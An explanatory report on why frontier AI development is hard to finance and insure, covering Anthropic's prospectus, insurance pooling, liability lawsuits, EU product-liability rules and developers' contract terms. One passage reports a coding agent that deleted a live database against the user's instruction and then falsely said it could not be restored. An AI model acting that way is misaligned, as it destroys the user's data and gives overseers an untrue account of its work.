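# Why frontier AI development is hard to finance and insure

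## Who pays for frontier AI and who carries its risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Each commits billions of dollars to computing before anyone knows how its next model will behave or what customers will pay for it. When a model later does harm, for example by deleting a client's records or giving dangerous medical advice, someone has to bear the cost. Financiers give a developer money beforehand in the hope of a return, while insurers charge the developer or its customers a fee and promise to pay them after a loss. Both have to estimate how a model will turn out, and their estimates for frontier models are poor.

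### The parties and what they stand to lose

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 that gives an unusually full view of a developer's finances. US law requires this disclosure document before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the filing that revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025. Computing, the largest expense, cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth $630 billion for future computing. It cannot cancel 70% of that by value, so it must pay about $441 billion even if demand falls short.

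Many of those customers are deployers, businesses that use a developer's model in their own work or products. Tully counts 11,900 businesses that each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year. The table lists all the parties involved.

| Party | Pays or puts in | Receives | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wages, computing, damages if it is liable | Fees from customers, money from investors | The whole business |
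| Shareholder | The price of the shares | A part of the company's value and of any profit it pays out | The price of the shares, and no more |
| Lender | A loan | Interest, then the loan back | Whatever the borrower cannot repay |
| Cloud company | Data centres and chips | Rent for computing, a cut of model sales | Rent it was counting on, if the developer fails |
| Deployer | Fees to the developer, premiums to an insurer | A cheaper or better service | Its own losses and its customers' claims |
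| Insurer | Claims, up to an agreed maximum | Premiums | Far more than the premiums, in a bad year |
| Reinsurer (an insurer of insurers) | Part of other insurers' largest claims | Part of their premiums | Large sums to many insurers at once |
| Injured third party | Nothing | Compensation, if someone is liable and can pay | Health, money, work or reputation |

One company can hold several of these roles. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Microsoft rents computing to Anthropic, sells its models, competes with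 it and owns part of it. If Anthropic failed, Microsoft would lose a computing customer, a product line and an investment at once, though it would also have one fewer competitor.

Unlike everyone else in the table, injured third parties did not choose their exposure or negotiate a price for it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT, had no such agreement with OpenAI and have sued the company. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) describes their lawsuit as one of several that test who should pay for what AI systems do.

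### How insurance works

Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in any year. The average loss is $300 a year, but in any given year the owner loses either nothing or $300,000. An insurer covering 100,000 such houses expects about 100 fires a year, costing $30 million. If the fires are independent, the number will stay between roughly 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. The insurer can therefore charge each owner a premium of $400. It collects $40 million, pays out between $24 million and $36 million nearly every year, and uses the rest for staff, profit and reserves.

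This arrangement, called pooling, replaces each owner's risk of a ruinous loss with a fairly steady bill for the group, though it does not make fires rarer. Each policy also has a limit, the most it will pay, which here might be the $300,000 the house is worth.

Pooling depends on the fires being independent. A single wildfire that destroyed 10,000 of the houses would cost $3 billion, or 75 years of premiums. Insurers call losses correlated when a shared cause harms many policyholders at once, and they protect themselves against such losses by buying insurance from reinsurers. A reinsurer might agree to pay the part of a year's claims above $50 million, up to a limit. It can afford to do so because it pools Californian wildfires with Japanese earthquakes and North Sea storms, which are largely independent of one another.

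Insurance policies cover two broad kinds of loss. A first-party loss falls on the policyholder, as when an AI system deletes the company's own data. A liability loss arises when the policyholder harms someone else, who then sues. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers, universities and AI developers, argues that three groups need both kinds of cover: the businesses that build AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), the businesses that deploy them, and the developers of the underlying models.

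### How equity differs from debt

A company can raise outside money by selling part of itself (equity) or by borrowing (debt). Suppose a baker needs $200,000. A lender provides half at 8% interest, and a shareholder provides the other half in return for half of the business. If the bakery grows into a chain worth $10 million, the shareholder's half is worth nearly $5 million, while the lender still collects $8,000 a year and eventually the original $100,000. If the bakery fails and the ovens sell for $60,000, the lender takes all of it because lenders are paid first, and the shareholder gets nothing.

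A shareholder can sensibly back a venture that will probably fail if success would be profitable enough. A lender cannot, because it gets no share of the success. An insurer is in much the same position as the lender, since the most it can keep in a year is the premium, and it may have to pay the policy's full limit. Wide uncertainty about a frontier developer may therefore attract shareholders, who would share in any enormous profits, but deter insurers, for whom the outcomes differ only in the size of the claims.

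Some instruments fall between debt and equity, such as convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms. Anthropic had issued such notes, and their value rose with the company's. Accounting rules count that rise as a cost to the company. Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to this charge, which used up no cash.

### When one side knows more than the other

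Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows more about the risk than the other. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the gearbox slips when the buyer does not. Buyers who fear hidden faults offer less, and owners of sound cars may then decide not to sell.

Insurance buyers usually know more about their own risk than the insurer does, which causes two problems. The first is adverse selection, in which the riskiest buyers tend to want cover most and the insurer cannot tell them from the rest. For example, half the people in a town might have good teeth and cost $200 a year to treat, while the other half have bad teeth and cost $1,000. A dental insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge at least $600. People who know their teeth are good drop out, the average cost of those who stay rises to $1,000, and the insurer has to raise the premium to match.

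Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A driver with a full damage waiver on a hired car will try a tighter parking space than he would in his own. Insurers respond by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss, or by making cover conditional on precautions they can check.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats information asymmetry as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers cannot see which models a business runs or what it uses them for, and cannot confirm that the safeguards it describes exist. Developers also have incomplete information about their own customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

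The usual remedy for information asymmetry is disclosure, and Anthropic disclosed a good deal. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the body of its prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). But a company can disclose only what it knows. Someone selling a car knows about its gearbox, whereas a developer may be unable to say how its own model will act in a situation that nobody has tried. Disclosure can't fix this problem, because both sides of the deal lack the information.

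### Why a model is unlike an ordinary product

A developer cannot fully know how its model will behave, because the model learns its behaviour in training. An engineer who designs a lift specifies the load, the cable and the brake, and an inspector can compare the finished lift with the drawings. A developer instead specifies a training process, in which a computer gradually adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well on examples and tests. No line of code in the model sets out when it may promise a refund, so a tester can only try many situations and see what happens. The stakes rise as models begin to act on their own. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they might do harm "independently and at scale".

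A model also changes with each version, so last year's claims come from a weaker system doing easier work. Fire insurers, by contrast, can rely on decades of records because buildings burn much as they did in the past. A deployer that switches to a new model gets better performance on most tasks and, quite possibly, a new set of mistakes. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and that ability is improving faster than reliability.

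Many businesses also depend on each model. Three developers supply over 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in a model can be present for every customer from the hour of release, and an attacker who discovers it can use it against all of them. Car makers have recalled vehicles by the million for shared defects too, but the crashes caused by a faulty brake happen one by one, over months or years. Because developers control their models centrally, they can withdraw a bad version for everyone within a day, which no car maker can do, but whether they do so in time depends on how quickly someone notices the flaw.

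### An invented example

Larkfield is an invented company that sells furniture online. Its figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of how often real systems fail. Larkfield runs a customer-service agent on a developer's model and pays the developer $2 million a year. The agent handles 1 million cases a year, so the developer receives $2 per case.

One case in 10,000 goes wrong, at an average cost of $5,000, which makes 100 bad cases and $500,000 a year. The agent may promise a refund that Larkfield does not owe, for example, or cancel a hotel's order for 40 beds. As with the house fires, if the errors are independent, their number will usually stay between 80 and 120, so Larkfield can budget about $500,000 a year for them as a running cost, as a shop does for theft.

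There is also a 1% chance each year that a defect in the shared model costs Larkfield $50 million. For example, a new version might let strangers persuade the agent to hand over other customers' payment details. This risk also averages $500,000 a year, but Larkfield can't budget for it as a regular expense, because the cost is zero in 99 years out of 100 and equal to 25 years of developer fees in the other. Larkfield would like someone else to take on the risk. The developer earns only $2 million a year from the contract, so it has reason to refuse to cover a $50 million loss. An insurer has to consider how many of its other policyholders use the same model.

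### Plenty of capital and little insurance

CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity without insurance is almost a forbidden one. It gives the example of 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off the insurance that tankers carrying Iranian oil needed to enter nearly all major ports, and Iran's exports plummeted. A lack of insurance has not yet stopped frontier developers, even though Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

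According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public. The public offering and a concurrent private sale brought in another $117.6 billion before costs, for a total of about $259 billion. CSIS notes that OpenAI's insurance reportedly covers up to roughly $300 million. Investors have given Anthropic more than 800 times what insurers reportedly promised OpenAI, although these are different companies, and money to spend is not equivalent to a limit on claims.

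## Listing the possible losses and who would be liable for them

Whether $300 million of insurance is enough depends on what a developer's models do and whom the courts hold responsible. Testudo Global, an insurer that specialises in AI, counted nearly eleven times as many US lawsuits over generative AI by 2025 as by 2021, according to CSIS. The counts are cumulative and started from a small base, so some steep growth was inevitable. The cases themselves are more informative because they differ widely in what went wrong, who sued whom and how much money was at stake.

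### What has gone wrong so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. That award covered one customer. If 100,000 customers relied on the same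 wrong answer, damages at that rate would reach about 65 million Canadian dollars.

A false statement can also hurt someone who never used the system. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, lost a customer's contract and sued Google after Google's AI search summaries wrongly named the company as a defendant in a lawsuit, according to Andrews in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*.

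AI agents can cause losses through their actions as well as through false statements. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the records, and Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund, so the harm was mostly lost time and alarm. Without a working backup, the deletion might have destroyed a business.

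Copyright has produced the largest bill. In 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount.

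Anthropic could still owe more after that payment. The authors gave up claims over its past copying of their books, but they kept claims over its models' output and over its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of 1,802 works opted out. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a work, those works could cost Anthropic about $270 million more, and a group of 100 authors and publishers who opted out has already sued, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Several appeals against the settlement followed in August, including two from law firms seeking a share of the fees and one from a class member whose objections include the size of the payouts. The case is one of dozens that copyright owners have brought, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

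The suits over deaths and delusions concern the product's effect on its users. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent on it. The company faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, and a coalition of state attorneys general opened an investigation. Eight more states sued on 14 October. In its October coverage of those suits, Tech Policy Press reported allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

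These claims are hard to price, but a 2025 case offers a rough guide. A Florida jury awarded more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software, although EconoFact notes that the jury held the company only partly responsible. About $200 million of the award was punitive damages, which punish a defendant and can far exceed the victim's loss.

The leading discrimination case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was turned down every time. He sued Workday, although the employers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Neither order decided whether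 the software discriminates. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. With so many possible claimants, even small awards would total a large sum.

Criminals also misuse AI. A fraudster used deepfake videos of colleagues to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending out about $25 million. The victim of a fraud would normally sue the thief, but the thief has usually disappeared. To recover from the developer of a model used in the fraud, the victim would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the crime and could have prevented it. Such a claimant might well cite Anthropic's own estimate of its revenue from customers who break its rules.

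Some losses arise under laws not written with AI in mind. Andrews reports that the insurer Coalition examined nearly 200 cyber claims and found that 5% of the web privacy claims involved chatbots. The claimants argued that recording a chat without consent breached a 1969 Florida wiretapping law. A developer that listed only its possible liabilities under AI-specific laws would miss such claims.

### What a claimant has to prove

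Most of these claims fall under tort law, the body of law that lets people recover money for wrongs other than broken contracts. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case. Suppose that the agent of Larkfield, the invented furniture shop, tells a customer that a bunk bed will hold 150 kilograms when its limit is 80. The bed collapses, and the customer breaks a hip and loses $200,000 in medical bills and wages. The customer can sue Larkfield or the developer of the underlying model, or both.

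The commonest route is negligence, which has four elements:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
2. The defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company.
3. That failure caused the harm.
4. The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

The claim against Larkfield looks fairly easy. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which is closely related to negligence but also requires that the claimant reasonably relied on a false or misleading statement. Rivers found that a company owes its customers reasonable care over everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one page against another. He did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave him no information about it. The airline also did not produce the contract terms it said protected it, so a company that prepared its case more thoroughly might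 do better.

To sue the developer, the customer must first show that the developer owed them a duty, even though the two never dealt with each other. This is often possible for a physical injury such as a broken hip. US courts are much more reluctant to find a duty when the loss is purely financial or emotional, as many harms from chatbots are. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

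Product liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. The claimant must show that the product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect caused the injury. US law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a missing bolt in a bed, and the maker is liable even if it was careful. A design defect exists when the design makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous. To prove one in many states, the claimant must describe a safer design the maker could reasonably have used. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk.

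These categories don't fit a model well. Every customer of a given version uses the same trained numbers, so no single copy is faulty, and there are no drawings to compare the model with. Most claims are therefore likely to be about design. The bunk-bed customer would have to propose a better way of training or restricting the model and show that it would have worked at a reasonable cost, which would take an experiment few injured people can afford.

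It is also uncertain whether software counts as a product. Developers usually supply it "as is", under contracts that disclaim liability. In the twentieth century, courts rejected such disclaimers for physical goods but allowed them for software, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The ruling decided only that the case could proceed, and it does not bind other courts.

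Under strict liability in its fullest form, the claimant has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. A company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for its neighbour's cracked walls even if it took every precaution. US courts reserve this rule for a few unusually dangerous activities, so they would be unlikely to apply it to running an AI customer-service agent.

The rule that makes employers liable for their staff can't be applied to AI agents unless lawmakers give the agents legal duties or courts ask what a human in the agent's place should have done. A shop is liable for its van driver running someone over only if the driver committed a tort, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach.

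### Why fault and causation are hard to settle

A court can judge a surgeon by asking other surgeons what they would have done, but AI developers have no settled practice to compare against. Their safety methods change from one version to the next, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* doubts that courts and states have the resources, knowledge or uniformity to set clear standards under these conditions. It is also unclear what a model's performance should be measured against. Suppose Larkfield's agent misstates a weight limit once in 10,000 answers and its human staff did so once in 1,000. The agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, but it may make them on questions that no human would get wrong, so a jury could reasonably find for either side.

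Causation can also be hard to prove, because a model's answers usually involve some randomness and the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. An expert may be able to say how much an extra safeguard would have reduced errors overall, but not whether it would have prevented a particular error. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose 100 customers each lose $200,000, and the missing safeguard would have prevented 40 of those losses. Each customer can show only a 40% chance that their own loss was avoidable, so on a strict application of the test every claim fails. If the safeguard would have prevented 60, every claim succeeds, and total liability rises from zero to $20 million. Experts could easily disagree over whether the figure was 40 or 60.

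Several parties also usually contribute to the harm. Larkfield wrote the agent's instructions and may have left out the weight limits, and the customer may have ignored a label on the bed. The Tesla jury assigned about a third of the fault for the crash to the company and the rest to the driver. A developer whose model runs in thousands of businesses would face a new dispute over how to divide the fault in each case.

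Legal scholars have suggested ways to address these problems. Ramakrishnan would apply a malfunction doctrine from product liability to negligence. If the brakes on a new car fail, the buyer can in some circumstances ask the court to infer a defect from the failure, without identifying the faulty part. A similar inference for models would spare claimants the impossible task of finding the fault among billions of parameters, but it would also expose developers to claims over errors that no known method prevents. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different approaches for different kinds of AI harm and ask whether tort law can manage that variety. An insurer could accept the variety if it knew which approach applied to which harm.

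### The European Union's rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing liability rules for software, though it has dropped half of its original plan. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Claims for discrimination, damaged reputation or purely financial loss therefore still depend largely on the laws of 27 countries.

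The other half, the revised Product Liability Directive, survived, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older models stay under the old rules, but developers release new ones so often that this exception will matter less each month.

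Under the directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely. This helps claimants who cannot establish why a model gave a particular answer. Makers remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control, and they cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

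Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or destroyed data. It does not cover property or data used only for work, so a business in Lemkin's position would get nothing. A maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Developers might try this defence often, because nobody can predict much about a new model. The directive also excludes mere information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong statement about a bunk bed is a software defect or only bad information.

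### One harm under two rulings

The books case shows how much money can depend on an undecided point of law. By the time of the settlement, both sides knew the main facts, including roughly how many works Anthropic had downloaded. If the case had gone to trial, the authors might have lost and received nothing. If they had won, a jury would have chosen a sum for each work within limits set by statute. The table applies possible awards to all 482,460 works.

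| Outcome | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wins | $0 | $0 |
| Authors win, minimum for ordinary infringement | $750 | $362 million |
| Actual settlement | About $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Authors win, maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The US District Court for the Northern District of California described $750 per work as the most common award in copyright cases, so a win for Anthropic and an award of $362 million, or $750 for each work, were both plausible rulings. An award of the maximum for every work was much less likely, but it would have exceeded four times Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, and that possibility presumably affected the negotiations.

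An analyst who gave the authors an even chance of winning and expected damages of $750 a work would have estimated an average loss of $181 million. With the same odds and $10,000 a work, the estimate would have been $2.4 billion. Further testing of the model would not narrow that gap, because the uncertainty is about what a judge and jury would do. House fires are much easier in this respect, because an insurer can confirm that a house burned down without waiting for an appeal.

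### Clearer rules or case-by-case law

Some proposals for reform would make liability more predictable, and others would make it heavier or lighter. These two aims are easy to confuse. Larkfield, for example, faces a 1% annual risk of a $50 million defect. If the developer were strictly liable for the whole loss, it would pay an average of $500,000 a year. Under negligence, it would pay only when claimants could prove fault. If they could do so in 10% to 60% of cases, the average would be $50,000 to $300,000 a year, but an insurer would not know where in that range it fell. Strict liability would therefore cost the developer more but make the cost easier to estimate. A shield against liability would also make the developer's cost easy to estimate, because the loss would stay with Larkfield and its customers.

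The argument for strict liability starts with the difficulty of proving fault. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) says that current law falls short because it requires proof of negligence and restricts punitive damages. He would relax both limits. A developer that must pay for harm regardless of fault has reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) argues more generally that liability gives companies a financial reason to test for risks before release.

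Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that making businesses strictly liable would add a second layer of insurance for many losses that people already insure themselves against, for example through health cover. Customers would pay for the second layer through higher prices, and would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost. This objection seems right for an injury such as a broken hip, but weaker for a ruined reputation or a lost job, which few people insure.

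Leaving AI liability law to the courts is slow. The books case against Anthropic began in 2024 and was still producing appeals in the second half of 2026, by which time the company had replaced its models several times. Large cases also tend to settle, which spares both sides the risk of trial but leaves everyone else without a precedent. As EconoFact notes, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement did not resolve the underlying legal question. Supporters of relying on the courts can argue that judges see real injuries and adjust the rules as the technology changes, whereas a statute written in 2024 might already describe the wrong systems. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* concedes that this approach would be appealing if courts were expert and efficient and suits were well founded.

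Legislatures may be no better placed to set liability rules. AI Frontiers reports that more than 1,000 AI-related bills are under consideration across the United States, most of them at the state level, so a developer that sells nationally could face dozens of different standards. A federal law that overrides state laws could fix this, but Congress would have to agree on one and might choose a weak standard.

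Anthropic has mostly argued for keeping existing liability rules. In April 2026 it opposed an Illinois bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026), and backed another that would require developers to publish safety plans. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state AI laws, but the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in October that it preserved state common law on liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and criticises the draft as too weak overall.

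In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability. He writes that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also rejects the view that liability alone is enough to ensure safety.

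This would protect developers less than the Illinois shield, and it would keep their incentive to do more than the rules require. It stops well short of the strict liability that Weil wants, although Amodei's reference to "existing product liability rules" makes the difference less clear, since some of those rules do not depend on fault. Losses would remain nearly as uncertain as they are now, because a developer could pass every test the law required and still have to wait for a jury to decide whether it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan agrees that liability needs regulation beside it but is more pessimistic about tort law, which he considers inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects "actively perverse". He wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to investigate the risks before anyone is hurt.

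## Dividing losses between developer and customer by contract

Courts decide what a company owes to the people it has harmed. A developer and a business customer can also agree in advance which of them will bear a loss. A business the size of Larkfield, the invented furniture shop, usually accepts terms that the developer wrote. These terms affect how much of the loss from a faulty model the developer bears, so its insurers and investors have reason to read them closely.

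### What the clauses do

A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it will work as the manual describes. A disclaimer removes promises that the law would otherwise add to the sale, often with the words "as is". If the developer breaks a promise, the customer can claim compensation, but a liability cap limits the total. A separate clause usually rules out compensation for indirect losses such as lost profits. The contract may also list exceptions to the cap, such as deliberate wrongdoing.

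An indemnity is a promise to pay for certain losses or claims that fall on the other party. If a photographer sued Larkfield over a picture the model generated, a developer that had given Larkfield a copyright indemnity would hire the lawyers and pay any damages.

Some contracts also include service levels, audit rights or insurance clauses. A service level sets a measurable standard, most often the share of time the service is running, and the customer gets a partial refund if the developer misses it. An audit right lets the customer inspect the developer's controls or send someone to do so. An insurance clause requires a party to hold a policy of a stated size, because a company with no money cannot pay an indemnity.

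### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for businesses do not promise that the model will give right answers. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects", but not that their output would be accurate. It also offered customers a yearly copy of an independent auditor's report, which covered security controls but not the model's behaviour. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service* and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate or free of errors.

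Anthropic also requires businesses to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Such a notice might not help Larkfield much in court, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case did not expect customers to double-check information on the airline's website.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for agents' actions on their behalf, including purchases. If an agent ordered 400 mattresses when the customer wanted 40, the customer would have to take up the error with the bank or payment provider. In October 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded a similar change by Google Cloud, which extended its list of forbidden uses to AI agents. A customer that uses an agent for a high-risk activity therefore breaks the contract.

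OpenAI and Anthropic cap what they owe a customer at that customer's last 12 months of fees. ConductAtlas (2026) lists this cap in OpenAI's current agreement, which it says took effect on 1 January 2026.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability caps differ less than the exceptions to them. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and its indemnities. Anthropic lifts its cap only for indemnities, and expressly applies it to claims for negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap when the wrongdoing was deliberate, so the difference probably matters most for gross negligence, or extreme carelessness.

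OpenAI's 2025 agreement also had a narrower exception for security failures. If OpenAI broke its security commitments, a customer could claim lost profits as well as direct costs, but the 12-month cap still applied to the total unless the failure was grossly negligent.

### Copyright indemnities

Intellectual property is the main exception to this caution. Early indemnities covered fairly narrow tools, such as image generators, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content*. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that OpenAI, Google, IBM and Anthropic had made comparable promises by the end of that year. These promises generally did not cover free users.

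The table compares the main terms. Microsoft's row reflects its 2023 commitment, and the other rows draw on later terms.

| Developer | What the indemnity covers | Conditions include | It leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over its services and their output | Using the safety and citation features provided; having the right to use the input | Altered output, trademark claims, beta services, voices made with its Prompt-to-Voice tool |
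| Anthropic | Intellectual property claims over paid use, training data and output | Following the usage rules; letting Anthropic run the defence | Altered output, trademark claims, patented inventions that appear in output |
| Google | Intellectual property claims over training data and the output of listed services | Paying for the service; stopping use of output once a rights holder complains | Trademark claims, preview products |
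| Microsoft | Copyright claims over Copilot output | Using the built-in filters | Free versions |

Google's protection depends on which product a customer chooses. In April 2026 Google Cloud (2026) listed generally available versions of its own models, including Gemini, as indemnified. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces the wording behind the conditions in the table, and Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes the clause that excludes previews. A customer that tries a new model before its general release may therefore give up the indemnity without noticing.

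A shop that buys its agent through another software company may also lack protection against infringement claims. In its terms for AI features, the automation software company IPsoft declined to cover claims that output infringes someone's rights. A customer of such a company could not assume that the model developer's indemnity would cover it instead.

These indemnities can be large obligations for a developer because they are usually not subject to the cap. Sellers reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, and Anthropic's standard terms are consistent with that. An adverse ruling on the output of one Claude model could lead to claims against thousands of customers, all of whom could ask Anthropic to defend them. The authors who settled over pirated books kept their claims about output, and claims of that kind might be brought against customers.

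A developer can limit the damage after a claim appears. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could buy the necessary rights or change the service, and if neither was feasible, it could end the contract and refund any prepaid fees. These steps stop new claims from building up but do nothing about output customers have already published.

### Larkfield's $50 million loss

Suppose Larkfield, which pays its developer $2 million a year, suffers the rare $50 million defect when a new version of the model leaks shoppers' payment details. Shoppers' claims come to $35 million, investigation and repairs cost $5 million, and Larkfield loses $10 million in profit on missed sales.

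The table shows the most the developer would pay under various terms. The last column multiplies that sum by the 1% annual chance of the defect.

| Terms | Developer pays at most | Larkfield bears at least | Average yearly cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $2 million | $48 million | $20,000 |
| Cap of five times yearly fees | $10 million | $40 million | $100,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity for shoppers' claims, 12-month cap on the rest | $37 million | $13 million | $370,000 |
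| Uncapped promise to pay for everything | $50 million | $0 | $500,000 |

Even the $2 million in the first row is optimistic. Larkfield would have to show that the developer had broken a promise or a legal duty, and the developer would point to the words "as is". A copyright indemnity would not help because the dispute does not involve copyright.

The cap also depends on what Larkfield has paid, not on what it could lose. If the defect struck three months into the contract, Larkfield would have paid $500,000 and, under Anthropic's wording, could recover no more than that. If the developer later halved its prices, the cap would halve too, but a leak of payment details would cost as much as before. Competition that lowers model prices therefore reduces customers' protection under this kind of clause.

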